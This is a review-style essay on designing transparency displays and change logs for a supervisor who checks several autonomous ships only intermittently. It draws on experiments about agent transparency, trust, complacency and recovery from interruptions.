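When Ship C's link fails, the supervisor needs more than a time stamp. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal for drones in which a red cross marks where contact ended and a label gives the time. Lines on the map show where the vehicle was heading, where its programming sends it after a loss of contact, and where it will go once contact returns. Lyons and Havig suggest showing the range of places where the vehicle could be. After 40 minutes of silence, a ship with a top speed of 12 knots could be anywhere within eight nautical miles of its last reported position, ignoring currents. If it is following its programmed route, the likely area is much smaller. The display should show both areas, because the smaller one is useful only if the ship is behaving as planned.

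At the reasoning level, a returning supervisor needs to know which assumptions have changed. They probably understood at 2:00 why Ship B was taking the inshore route, so rereading the full explanation would waste most of a short check. It would be more useful to learn that the route assumed five miles of visibility and visibility has since dropped to one. If every assumption still holds, a single line can confirm it.

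The projections should include how long the supervisor can safely leave the ship (its neglect time, recalculated for present conditions) and when the ship next needs a decision. A continuous watcher can do without both. The two times can be far apart. Ship A may need a choice between two ports at 5:00 but enter a busy traffic lane at 3:30, when somebody should be watching. On Ship C, the deadline for a decision also depends on the link. If a decision takes effect at 4:00 and the last contact before then ends at 3:20, the supervisor has to decide by 3:20. The kind of projection SAT calls for, such as a 95 per cent chance of a successful voyage, doesn't help the supervisor decide when to come back.

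Even with these additions, the three levels contain no explicit record of what happened while the supervisor was away. Suppose Ship B made an emergency stop for a fishing boat at 2:15 and was back on course by 2:25. A supervisor who checks at 2:40 sees a normal status, sound reasons and a good forecast. All of this is correct, but it doesn't show that the ship nearly hit the boat.

The closest item in the SAT model is performance history, which Chen and colleagues list under both reasoning and projection. It helps people judge how far to rely on the agent. A statement that Ship B has completed 48 of its last 50 passages without help would be an example, but it would not reveal the stop at 2:15. Lee had earlier recommended that systems show the history of their purpose and process as well as their performance.

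Lyons and Havig come closer to what a returning supervisor needs. They propose that a robot found in an unexpected place give a quick debrief on when the mission changed, why, and what the change did or did not achieve. The person could then ask for details. But their debrief is for surprises, and a supervisor who sees Ship B back on course has no reason to be surprised. A change log would record the stop whether or not the supervisor was surprised.

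### Designing for a glance

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. Its display is a useful example of design for brief checks because a soldier on patrol cannot study a screen for long. Its designers, many of them from the group that developed the SAT model, revised the display several times.

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes a map display in which a vehicle icon followed a fixed path. The basic version showed current status. A fuller version marked areas that would hinder or help the robot, and the fullest added the robot's projected status and the uncertainty of its information.

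By 2018, the display had an "at a glance" panel of icons that the team had tested with users. One icon showed the robot's current action and another showed the main reason for it, such as saving time or resources. Others showed the action's predicted effect on the robot's resources and arrival time. The display also showed the robot's estimate of what its human teammates were doing, so that a soldier could spot a mistake. A later version, which Cha and colleagues describe, added detailed information about the logic behind the robot's goal, reasoning and predictions. According to the 2018 paper, participants in the experiment divided their attention between watching for threats and monitoring the display, but they never left and came back.

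Icons save time only once people know them. Boyce and colleagues based their design on the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between three ways of processing information. People can perceive some things directly, such as which of two bars is longer. They understand others through a learned convention, such as red for danger, and have to work out the rest, such as an unfamiliar symbol. A supervisor sees the icon for normal progress hundreds of times a week and the icon for a steering failure perhaps once a year, so the rare icon needs words beside it.

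Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed ecological interface design, which aims to let people see relationships they would otherwise have to calculate. Chen and colleagues give an example for a supervisor of several drones. Icons are larger for drones that can reach the target sooner and more solid for drones whose equipment suits the task better. If the nearest drone's icon is large but faint, the supervisor can see at once why the agent chose another drone. In a similar display for fuel, each block represents part of the tank, colours show how much each planned task will use, and a red line marks the level at which the vehicle must refuel. A supervisor could see that a detour would take Ship A below its reserve without doing any arithmetic.

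Some evidence suggests that the approach helps. Cha and colleagues cite a 2007 study of a petrochemical plant in which operators scored higher and diagnosed faults better with an ecological display than with the existing one. However, these operators were running the process, and diagnosing a fault as it develops is easier than reconstructing one that began half an hour ago.

Designers can also combine too much information. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that packs five kinds of evidence about trust into one small figure, using panels, colours and positions. They warn that people would need a long time to learn all the combinations and could confuse two that differ in only one detail. A designer can reduce that risk by combining only the things that supervisors use together, such as the fuel remaining and the fuel that the plan requires.

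Uncertainty is particularly hard to show. An increase in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend using ranges or graphics instead of single probabilities and training the people who use them, though they acknowledge that the research does not clearly favour one method. On a chart, a band around Ship B's projected path could widen where its future position is less certain. Separate green, yellow and red marks could show how far to trust the weather report, the radar and the chart data.

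Showing more information does not always help. In one study of automated air traffic control, which Chen and colleagues summarise, displaying the uncertainty in aircraft speed and heading worked better than displaying the system's estimate of a probability, but adding projected flight paths did not significantly improve accuracy.

The usual way to avoid crowding the first screen is to show detail only on request. But Chen and colleagues point out that if values appear in a drop-down menu and vanish when the operator moves away, the operator has to remember them while comparing options. The details should therefore open beside the summary and stay there. The first screen also needs to show when the ship's confidence has fallen, because a plain green flag gives supervisors no reason to look further.

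### The value of an extra detail

Designers can use a method from information theory, called the information bottleneck, to describe this choice mathematically. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) apply it in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Let *X* be the full set of facts, *Z* the simplified version that the person sees, and *Y* whatever the person needs to work out from it. The best simplification is the one that maximises

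*I*(*Y*;*Z*) − *β* · *I*(*X*;*Z*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. *I*(*Y*;*Z*) is informativeness, or how much the display reveals about what the person needs to know. *I*(*X*;*Z*) is complexity, or how much of the original detail the display keeps. *β* sets the penalty on complexity, so a higher *β* favours a simpler display.

In an invented example, Ship B can be in any of eight equally likely conditions. The supervisor has four possible responses, which are to leave the ship alone, check again sooner, change its route or stop it. Each response suits two of the conditions. Identifying one condition out of eight takes three bits and identifying one response out of four takes two. If *β* is 0.5, four possible displays score as follows:

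| What the display shows | Informativeness | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact condition | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0.5 |
| The response it calls for | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.0 |
| Only whether the ship needs a change of route or a stop | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| A detail unrelated to the response | 0 bits | 1 bit | −0.5 |

The exact condition and the two-way flag score the same because the exact condition takes too much reading and the flag leaves out half of what the supervisor needs. This result depends on what *Y* includes. If the supervisor must also judge whether the recommended response is right, the exact condition becomes relevant and the best display must show more of it.

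Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities correspond to anything people experience. They explained reward functions, which score each outcome an agent might bring about. In one experiment, 51 people saw heat maps that divided a five-by-five grid into one to eight regions according to the reward in each square. The participants then ranked features of the reward, planned the best path across the grid and rated their workload. A second experiment with 47 people used rewards attached to colours.

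Instead of informativeness, the researchers measured distortion, the average squared error in predicting the reward from the simplified map. The more a map distorted the rewards, the worse people understood them. On the grid, the correlation between distortion and correct ranking was −0.83 for randomly placed rewards and −0.97 for rewards that fell steadily with distance from one square. The correlations were weaker with colours, at −0.47 and −0.40. Distortion was not reliably related to how well people planned a path. The researchers suggest that the separate heat map was partly to blame, because participants had to carry its information over to the grid where they planned. The same problem could arise if a ship's risk map and chart were on different screens.

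The link between complexity and workload was less consistent. The correlation was clear for the random grid (0.53), but the other three (0.18 to 0.24) were not statistically significant on their own. Combining the data within each experiment and allowing for differences between participants produced a significant effect in both.

Sanneman and colleagues derive a practical rule from these results. A designer decides how much workload is acceptable, finds the corresponding complexity, and chooses the display with the least distortion at that complexity. For the three ships, the acceptable workload for a routine check might be whatever a supervisor can absorb in thirty seconds. The experiments don't show how many bits that is, because participants had no time limit and were not returning from other work. The method also assumes that the designer knows the true reward function, but nobody has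 a complete list of what could matter at sea.

### Status bars and plans in software agents

Designers of software agents face the same choices. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 agent systems and identified recurring interface features. One is a step-by-step trace of the agent's thoughts, plans and actions, which users can follow live or read afterwards. They warn that too little detail weakens oversight and too much overwhelms people. A full trace is a poor starting point for a supervisor who returns after a 45-minute run with hundreds of actions.

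They also found a gap in status reporting. Many systems show that the agent is working in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect, but few show whether the sandbox is still intact. A supervisor who has been away needs to know this first, because the limits they relied on when they left may no longer hold.

Plover, a system from July 2026, puts a summary above the trace. It controls an agent that operates ordinary programs by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a status bar that shows whether the system is planning, replanning, executing, paused, failed or waiting for the user. Beside this, it labels the plan draft, proposal or locked (approved by the user). The bar also shows the agent's progress through the steps, the time elapsed and whether the connection is working. This covers most of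 what a returning supervisor needs at level 1, but the paper mentions no estimate of when the agent will finish or next need help.

The plan itself appears as a list of steps that the user can edit. At any time *t*, it consists of completed steps *C*ₜ and pending steps *U*ₜ. Revisions must satisfy

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ

which means that a revision can change what the agent will do but cannot rewrite what it has done. Someone who left during step five can therefore come back and look for changes only in the steps that were still pending. A timeline marks each step as pending, running, completed or failed. It expands into a branching history of approved plans, with a label showing what caused each revision. Plover therefore keeps the kind of record that the three SAT levels lack.

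The system also checks whether the agent is stuck. If the agent keeps repeating the same actions and the screen barely changes, Plover stops the step, marks it as failed and proposes a way to recover, with a short reason. Without this check, a supervisor might return to find the agent still marked as executing after spending twenty minutes clicking a button that did nothing.

Venkatesan and colleagues designed the interface after six people tried an early prototype and most struggled to tell whether the agent was making progress. The paper's first author then helped the agent with 26 tasks it had failed or only partly completed alone. Results improved on 23 of them, with an average of two interventions per task. The researchers present this as an upper limit because the first author was an expert on the system. The test did not measure how quickly someone could understand the display after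 an absence.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) argues that an interface should make it easy both to leave and to return, because a task may run for hours while the user gives it only a few seconds at a time. The paper illustrates this design position with a desktop prototype called Orvlet but reports no user study.

The design has three modes of interaction. Users delegate when they state or revise a goal in words, adjust when they use an existing control such as a pause button, and check when they read the current state without giving an instruction. All three modes work on a shared description of the task:

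*T* = ⟨*G*, *C*, *S*, *A*, *H*⟩

*G* is the goal, *C* the constraints, *S* the observable state, *A* the available actions and *H* the history of what the agent has done. In SAT terms, the goal and state belong to level 1 and the constraints to level 2. The description has no separate element for projections.

In Orvlet, each task shrinks to a label at the edge of the screen showing its status and main control. Pointing at the label opens a card with more detail. The label fades after three seconds without activity, unless the task needs attention. If the agent needs information, its question stays attached to the task until the user reads or dismisses it.

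Several of the paper's principles would suit a shore centre. Controls should keep their place and meaning between visits, so that people can use what they learned last time. If the agent cannot determine the current state, the interface should show that. A blocked task should be obvious even to someone who did not see it become blocked.

Orvlet's examples, such as playing music, counting down to a break and comparing two share prices, are much less demanding than supervising ships. In each case, the current state is nearly all the user needs. Users check a task by reading its state, *S*, and see its history, *H*, in a separate view. That is reasonable for a music player, because it rarely matters if a song stopped and restarted while the user was away. But a supervisor who checked only Ship B's current state would miss something as important as its emergency stop at 2:15.

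## Does transparency help people with divided attention?

Researchers have tested status, reasoning and projection displays mostly on people who stayed in front of them. In some experiments, participants also had a second task, such as searching camera pictures for threats, so they gave the agent only part of their attention. These experiments are more useful here than ones in which people only watch the agent, because a shore supervisor has other work too. They still match the supervisor's situation only loosely, because someone with two tasks at one desk looks away from the agent for seconds at a time, while a shore supervisor can look away for forty minutes.

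All these experiments compare displays that differ in how much information the agent provides. Researchers may measure what people know about the agent, how well they make decisions, how hard they feel they are working, or how much they trust it. These outcomes do not always improve together, so whether transparency appears to work depends partly on which one the researchers measured.

### Watching a robot and looking for threats

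Several experiments used the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated supply robot with the at-a-glance icons. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) asked 60 people to monitor the robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. Each person used four displays, in an order that varied between participants. The simplest showed only status, and the others successively added the main reason for the robot's action, its predictions, and the uncertainty of its information.

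With the fuller displays, participants knew more about the robot and trusted it more, and they did not report a heavier workload. The improvement came mainly from adding predictions. Participants who saw the robot's predictions understood its actions better, and anticipated its next ones better, than when they saw only its reason. This is slightly surprising, because the reason is meant to explain the action. Perhaps a prediction makes the reason more concrete, since "saving time" is more informative to a soldier with an arrival time beside it. Adding uncertainty marks brought no further gain, and participants' knowledge of basic facts about the robot was much the same with every display. The effects were modest. Judging from the figures in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the choice of display accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation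 in how well people understood the robot and about 10 per cent of the variation in trust.

Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern a year earlier in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*. Participants followed the robot and its squad along a route with obstacles. Awareness and trust were highest when the display included predictions, and workload did not change.

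Greater trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it, but in most research of this kind the agent never made a mistake. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) therefore varied both the robot's transparency and its reliability in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*. Participants watched a simulated squad that included the robot while looking for targets around it. Each participant experienced all four combinations of high or low transparency and a reliable or unreliable robot. Neither factor changed how well they detected targets, how hard they felt they were working or how much they knew about the situation.

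The two experiments compared different things, so this result need not contradict the 2017 one. As the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) explains, the robot always displayed its actions, its reasons for them and the outcome it expected. The high-transparency version added only the underlying logic. In 2017, most of the gain came with the predictions, which every participant had in this experiment. Most likely, a display gains little from further reasoning once it covers the basics. On Ship B's first screen, a line about the fishing boat and a predicted clearance would be worth the space, but an account of how the ship weighs one risk against another probably would not.

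The robot's mistakes did affect trust. After participants saw it misread a situation, they kept rating it less reliable even when it made no more errors. Their ratings recovered slowly, and their confidence in those ratings stayed low for the rest of the trials. More transparency raised trust only while the robot was collecting or filtering information. This loss of trust depends on seeing the error, so a supervisor who missed Ship B's emergency stop would have no reason to trust the ship less.

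### Reasons as a check on bad advice

Knowing more about an agent matters mainly if it leads to better decisions, which the RoboLeader experiments measured directly. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city. Over three half-hour missions, the software agent RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Map icons and messages from a commander gave participants enough information to identify the wrong ones. Meanwhile, participants searched camera feeds for hostile targets, received a message about every thirty seconds, and answered questions from the commander, which also tested their situation awareness.

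The researchers treated accepting a wrong recommendation as a sign of complacency, or relying on automation without checking it. They divided participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and the third saw both the reason and how many hours old the report was.

In a second experiment with 60 new participants, the map showed hazards on the recommended route as well as the current one. The reasons were also longer, listing all the hazards and how RoboLeader had weighed them. The percentages below are calculated from the average counts for each group.

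| What RoboLeader's message contained | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: recommendation only | 93% | 54% | 39 points |
| First experiment: with a reason | 91% | 19% | 72 points |
| First experiment: with a reason and its age | 94% | 44% | 50 points |
| Second experiment: recommendation only | 69% | 17% | 52 points |
| Second experiment: with reasons | 68% | 15% | 53 points |
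| Second experiment: with reasons and their age | 74% | 25% | 49 points |

In the first experiment, adding a short reason cut the average number of wrong recommendations that participants accepted from 3.25 out of six to 1.14, and they accepted good advice almost as often. A reason probably helps because it gives people something specific to check. If RoboLeader cites a possible bomb and the commander has just reported that the area is clear, the participant can see a conflict that the recommendation alone would not reveal.

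Adding the age of the report undid most of the gain, raising wrong acceptances to 2.65. Wright and colleagues suggest that the time was worded ambiguously and that participants had too much information. Ambiguity seems the likelier cause, because the change added only one number to read. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because no group saw a clearly worded time.

Participants who saw reasons did no worse on the second task. Every group found about 45 targets, and participants who saw a reason raised fewer false alarms than those who saw only the recommendation (16.4 against 20.8). Rated workload did not differ reliably between groups. However, the simulation paused from when a participant acknowledged a recommendation until they made a decision, so reading a reason took no time away from the camera feeds. A supervisor's other work, such as answering the telephone, does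 not pause while they read, so this is weak evidence that showing reasons does not distract from other tasks.

Trust ratings would have misled a designer. The group that saw only the reason made the best decisions but trusted RoboLeader least, rating it 54.4 out of a possible 84. The group that also saw the age of the report rated it 61.6 but accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations. This group also did best at noticing people and objects around the convoy. Wright and colleagues suspect that its members neglected the route in favour of their other duties, which would mean that they noticed more around the convoy because they gave less attention to the most important decision.

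In the second experiment, giving reasons made no significant difference. Even without them, participants accepted only one wrong recommendation in six on average. But they rejected nearly a third of the good ones, compared with 7 per cent in the first experiment, and made slightly fewer correct decisions on average (13.2 out of 18, against 14.1). Seeing more hazards seems to have made people more willing to overrule RoboLeader, whether or not it was right. When the display gave reasons, participants who scored low on a questionnaire about how prone they were to complacency did better than high scorers. Without reasons, the two groups accepted wrong advice about equally often.

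Both experiments probably overstate how well the average watchkeeper would perform, because the researchers sent home five people who fell asleep, three in the first experiment and two in the second, and replaced them with people who stayed awake.

### Better judgement or readier agreement

People can also become more likely to accept an agent's bad advice when the agent gives a reason for it. This is clearest in studies where people choose between plans for uncrewed vehicles, because researchers can count how often each participant accepts good and bad advice.

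Early results were encouraging. In the US military project IMPACT, an agent proposed ways to use a mixed group of vehicles to defend a base, and students decided which plans to carry out. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also added predictions and their uncertainty. Students made the best decisions with the third display, accepting more good plans and rejecting more bad ones without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

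Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a revised interface and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Students again performed best with the fullest display, which now included uncertainty, but they took longer to respond. Showing uncertainty had not helped people monitor the squad robot, but it may have helped here because the students had to choose between plans, and doubt about one vehicle's speed in fog could change their choice. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, which summarises both IMPACT experiments, mentions no competing task, so the experiments are better evidence about people who can concentrate than about people with divided attention.

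Later experiments used a similar task with more decisions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes one in which 131 students each decided on 200 missions. An automated adviser compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, then recommended one. Its recommendation was right three times out of four. The plainer display showed how the adviser rated the importance of each criterion. The fuller display also showed which conditions the adviser had taken into account, such as rain on the route, and their predicted effect on each vehicle. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and felt less burdened.

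Two different changes can produce a result like this. People may become better at telling good advice from bad, which researchers call sensitivity. Or they may become more willing to agree with everything, which is a bias. Suppose the agent is right in a share *r* of cases, and a person accepts a share *a* of its correct advice and rejects a share *j* of its wrong advice. The share of correct decisions is then

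*ra* + (1 − *r*)*j*

When the agent is right 75 per cent of the time, accepting ten points more of the good advice raises overall accuracy by 7.5 points, while rejecting ten points more of the bad advice raises it by only 2.5. If the agent is right 99 per cent of the time, the gains are 9.9 points and 0.1, and a person who agrees with everything scores 99 per cent without reading anything. For a reliable ship, overall accuracy is almost no guide to whether the supervisor would catch a dangerous plan, so a test has to report *j* separately.

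Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues did separate the two in their work on concurrent tasks and time pressure. Transparency made participants better at telling good advice from bad, but most of the benefit came from accepting more good advice, and participants also became more biased towards agreeing. In 2021, Bhaskara and colleagues found that greater transparency made people reject less of the bad advice and made them worse at distinguishing it from the good. These findings seem to conflict with the first RoboLeader experiment, where the whole benefit came from rejecting bad advice. The length of the explanations may partly account for the difference. RoboLeader's reason was a few words that participants could compare with a message they had just read, whereas the planning displays set out several factors and their effects. People who don't work through such a list may take its thoroughness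 as a sign that the advice is sound.

A 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues fits that idea. They told participants how reliable the adviser would be before each block of decisions. The fuller display helped people reject bad advice when the adviser was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. The researchers concluded that in the latter case participants may not have examined the information closely enough. An explanation may therefore help least with a ship that almost never errs, because its supervisor has the least reason to read it carefully.

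Greater transparency helped people overall but did not offset the effects of time pressure in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision, and with 12 seconds they used the advice less accurately and felt more burdened. A supervisor who checks a ship for half a minute would have roughly the longer limit if there were one decision to make, but only about 10 seconds for each if there were three.

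One possible remedy is for the agent to flag advice it is unsure about, so that people read closely when it matters. The experiment with 131 students tested this by telling about half of them whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident each time. When confidence was lower, these students decided more slowly and rejected more advice, but they rejected more good advice as well as bad. The label brought no overall benefit and didn't make the fuller display more useful. A yellow mark beside Ship B's plan could likewise lead supervisors to overrule more plans without getting better at choosing which ones to overrule.

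*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that additional information improved performance only when recommendations came with it. Showing the information without a recommendation would avoid the temptation to agree, but facts about Ship B may be of little use to someone who has to work out the response alone.

### Navigators and control-room operators

Most of the people in these experiments were students. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) tested 34 nautical navigators on a task much closer to Ship B's. The navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

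For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they need to know when avoiding a collision, then developed the displays in workshops with five. Slides from van de Merwe's 2023 talk, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, show information sorted by the system's steps: the objects it has detected, the risks it has identified, the action it plans and how it carries the action out. A supervisor could follow the same steps to trace a fault.

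More transparency gave the navigators better situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness and increased workload overall, but transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on how well they understood the system's reasoning. This is valuable when a ship is among fishing boats, where a supervisor most needs to understand what it is doing. However, navigators took longer to grasp the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical uses. The navigators could also give the display their full attention, because interpreting it was their task. A supervisor who is also on the phone to a port would probably take even longer.

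Transparency may not help as much when automation takes on more of the work. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments in nuclear control room simulators. In the first two, the automation worked at the level of individual components, and transparent displays improved human performance. In the third, it took control of the plant to carry out procedures, and the benefit did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson caution against assuming that a principle that works for components also works for agents.

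The third experiment is more relevant here because an autonomous ship has more in common with the procedure automation than with a controller for a single valve. However, the experiment does not show why the benefit disappeared. The procedure automation also had its own displays, and operators may have paid less attention to explanations that appeared away from the plant readings. Van de Merwe's slides list poor integration among the limits of transparency, along with the risk that useful information gets lost in the noise. If poor integration is the problem, Ship B's reasons belong on the chart, next to the fishing boat they refer to. Moving the text will not help much if the problem is supervising an agent at all.

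### Why reviewers disagree

Several reviews have pooled experiments like these, and they disagree on whether transparency helps. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found a promising trend, with transparency generally improving performance without adding to workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Results for situation awareness were more mixed, and varied with the display's design and how researchers measured awareness.

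A 2020 review by Bhaskara and colleagues and a statistical analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, also broadly supported transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites all three reviews as evidence that transparency can go with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or heavier workload.

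Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, a human factors designer, reached a more sceptical conclusion from a meta-analysis of ten studies, which did not show that transparency improves task performance on average across comparable studies. In a talk to TorCHI, a Toronto group, Rajabiyazdi went further and argued that there is little evidence for transparency as a general principle, because designers have applied it in different ways, with contradictory results even in similar settings.

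Failing to show an average benefit is different from showing that there is none, especially when the studies disagree. Suppose ten studies find an average benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3. If all ten measured the same underlying effect, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average would run from about 0.21 to 0.59, a clear benefit. Now suppose the true effect differs between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the average becomes

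√((0.6² + 0.3²)/10) ≈ 0.21

and the interval widens to between −0.02 and 0.82, which includes zero. These numbers are invented, but they show how a meta-analysis can come out inconclusive even if transparency helps in most places. With this much variation, and effects that follow a normal distribution, it would do harm in about a quarter of settings. A company choosing one display for one shore centre should care more about that quarter than about the average.

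Some of the variation comes from what researchers count as transparency. Rajabiyazdi (2023) defines it broadly, as disclosing the complexity that automation otherwise hides. Under that definition, a five-word reason, a list of weighted factors and an ambiguous time stamp all qualify. The first RoboLeader experiment could support three different conclusions, depending on which conditions are compared. Compared with a bare recommendation, adding a reason helped a great deal, and adding a reason with its age helped much less. Adding the age to a recommendation that already had a reason did harm. A reviewer who takes one comparison from each experiment must choose among these.

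Whether transparency helps also depends on the task. People who must accept or reject a proposal can use an explanation immediately, but people who only monitor an agent may have no use for it. Van de Merwe similarly says in a slide presentation that transparency has limited effect when people have no means of control. The choice of outcome measure alone can also determine whether transparency appears to help. The navigators' experiment succeeded on awareness but failed on speed, so reviewers of task performance and reviewers of awareness could draw opposite conclusions from it.

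The three favourable reviews also have less independent support than their number suggests. Jessie Chen, who led the development of the SAT model, co-authored the squad-robot studies, the RoboLeader experiments and the first IMPACT experiment. These studies tend to share simulators, student participants and assumptions about what an agent should disclose. The later vehicle-planning experiments are useful partly because a different group ran them. They confirmed that people used advice more accurately with fuller displays, but also found the bias towards agreement.

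### From two tasks to a real absence

These results apply best to decisions that are still open when the supervisor returns. Suppose Ship A recommends one of two ports and needs an answer by 5:00. The supervisor accepts or rejects the recommendation before the ship acts, much as participants did with RoboLeader. A short reason should help the supervisor if they have information to check it against. RoboLeader's participants had been reading the commander's messages throughout the mission, but a supervisor returning from other work may have heard nothing from either port. If the ship recommends the northern port because the southern one is congested, that supervisor cannot easily check the claim. Showing the southern port's latest berth schedule beside the reason would give them evidence that did not come from the ship.

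No experiment described here tested how people interpret actions they never saw, such as Ship B's emergency stop. Participants in the robot experiments may have missed moments while looking for threats, but they had followed the events before and after. Experiments that take people away from an agent and then bring them back are better evidence of how well a display can inform them about what they missed.

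Explanations probably add more time to a decision when the supervisor has been away. In the second RoboLeader experiment, decisions took about 12.5 seconds with reasons and 10.9 without. If every check took 1.6 seconds longer, a supervisor who checked three ships every twenty minutes would lose only about 15 seconds an hour. But the participants already knew where the convoy was and what had just happened to it. A supervisor who does not know why Ship B is moving at eight knots has to find out before the ship's reasons for its next turn make sense.

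Predictions will probably help a returning supervisor more than reasons will. They brought most of the improvement in awareness of the squad robot, and they show the trend that the supervisor missed while away. A person who has been watching Ship B can see the fishing boat closing and estimate where it will be in five minutes, but someone who has just sat down sees only its current position. The benefit to returning supervisors is an inference from how the displays work, since the participants who benefited from predictions had been watching all along.

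The bias towards agreement, on the other hand, could well be stronger after an absence. A supervisor who doubts a ship's recommendation still needs to know enough to choose another course, and they lack that knowledge when they return. Participants in the experiments also had regular reminders to stay sceptical, because RoboLeader gave bad advice twice in every half-hour and the adviser in the vehicle-planning study was wrong on one mission in four. By contrast, a supervisor might go months without seeing a ship propose a bad turn. To find out whether an explanation still helps that supervisor, a shore centre would have to include occasional wrong recommendations in simulator training and record how often people reject them.

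## Catching up after time away

When the supervisor of the three ships sits down again at 2:40, they have to recall what they were trying to do with each ship, find out what has changed, judge whether it matters, and act or leave the ship alone. Displays of status, reasons and predictions mostly help the supervisor judge whether a change matters. The evidence on the other steps comes mainly from experiments on interruptions. Most of these simulated warships or drones, and the absences lasted about two minutes at most.

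### Recalling the goal and spotting the change

The psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton use a theory called memory for goals to explain how people lose track of suspended tasks. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what a person does. A suspended goal loses activation over time. Rehearsing it raises its activation again, and so does seeing a cue that was present when the person suspended it. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) explains that in monitoring, each item a person has to watch is a separate goal. A supervisor who turns from three ships to a voyage plan therefore suspends several goals at once, and the voyage plan contains no cues to them. A note left on Ship B's panel, such as "approve inshore route once the fishing boats have gone", would be a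 cue.

Finding what changed is also hard, because the flicker or movement that normally draws the eye to a change is gone if the person was looking elsewhere when it happened. They can then find the change only by comparing the scene with their memory of it. People often miss even large changes in simple scenes this way, a failure psychologists call change blindness.

People overrate their ability to notice changes. Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* describes an experiment in which undergraduates looked for threatening changes on a map of aircraft, both while watching it and after a minute of mental arithmetic. With only the map, they correctly identified 34 per cent of the critical changes. Their confidence in their ability to do the task fell by 26 per cent after they tried it.

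In 2008, Mark St. John and Harvey Smallman combined the two problems in a framework with four stages:

| Stage | When it happens | What the supervisor of Ship B does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time change detection | Before leaving | Notices that fishing boats are gathering |
| Preparation | Just before leaving | Settles what to check on return |
| Reorientation | On return | Recalls the route and what they meant to check |
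| Detection after the event | On return | Finds and understands the emergency stop at 2:15 |

A shore supervisor usually chooses when to turn away from a ship and so has time to prepare, unless an alarm from another ship cuts the visit short. Time away makes the later stages harder because the supervisor's memory fades while the ship's situation changes.

### A log against a replay

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes tested several ways for software to help people detect changes after they had happened. The 35 participants, many recruited from the public through an online advertisement, watched a map of about 50 aircraft around their own ship in three 15-minute scenarios. Each scenario contained about 36 changes that the instructions defined as significant. In about half, an aircraft crossed one of three range rings on its way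 towards the ship. In the others, a new aircraft appeared, or an existing one sped up, lost altitude, turned towards the ship or left its air lane. Participants reported a change by clicking on the aircraft and then on the attribute that had changed.

The screen went blank without warning five times in each scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for 120 seconds, while the aircraft kept moving. One or two changes happened during each short gap, and five or six during each long one.

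Each participant used one of five displays. Smallman and St. John's review of the experiment supplies the percentages below.

| Display | Help it offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | None | 60% of changes reported |
| Plain replay | Replayed the time since the last gap began at 20 times normal speed | 60% reported, and more slowly than with the map only |
| Marked replay | Added red triangles and a sound to changes during the replay | Nearly 80% reported |
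| Lasting markers | Kept a red triangle on each changed aircraft until the participant reported it | Few misses, but the most errors about what had changed |
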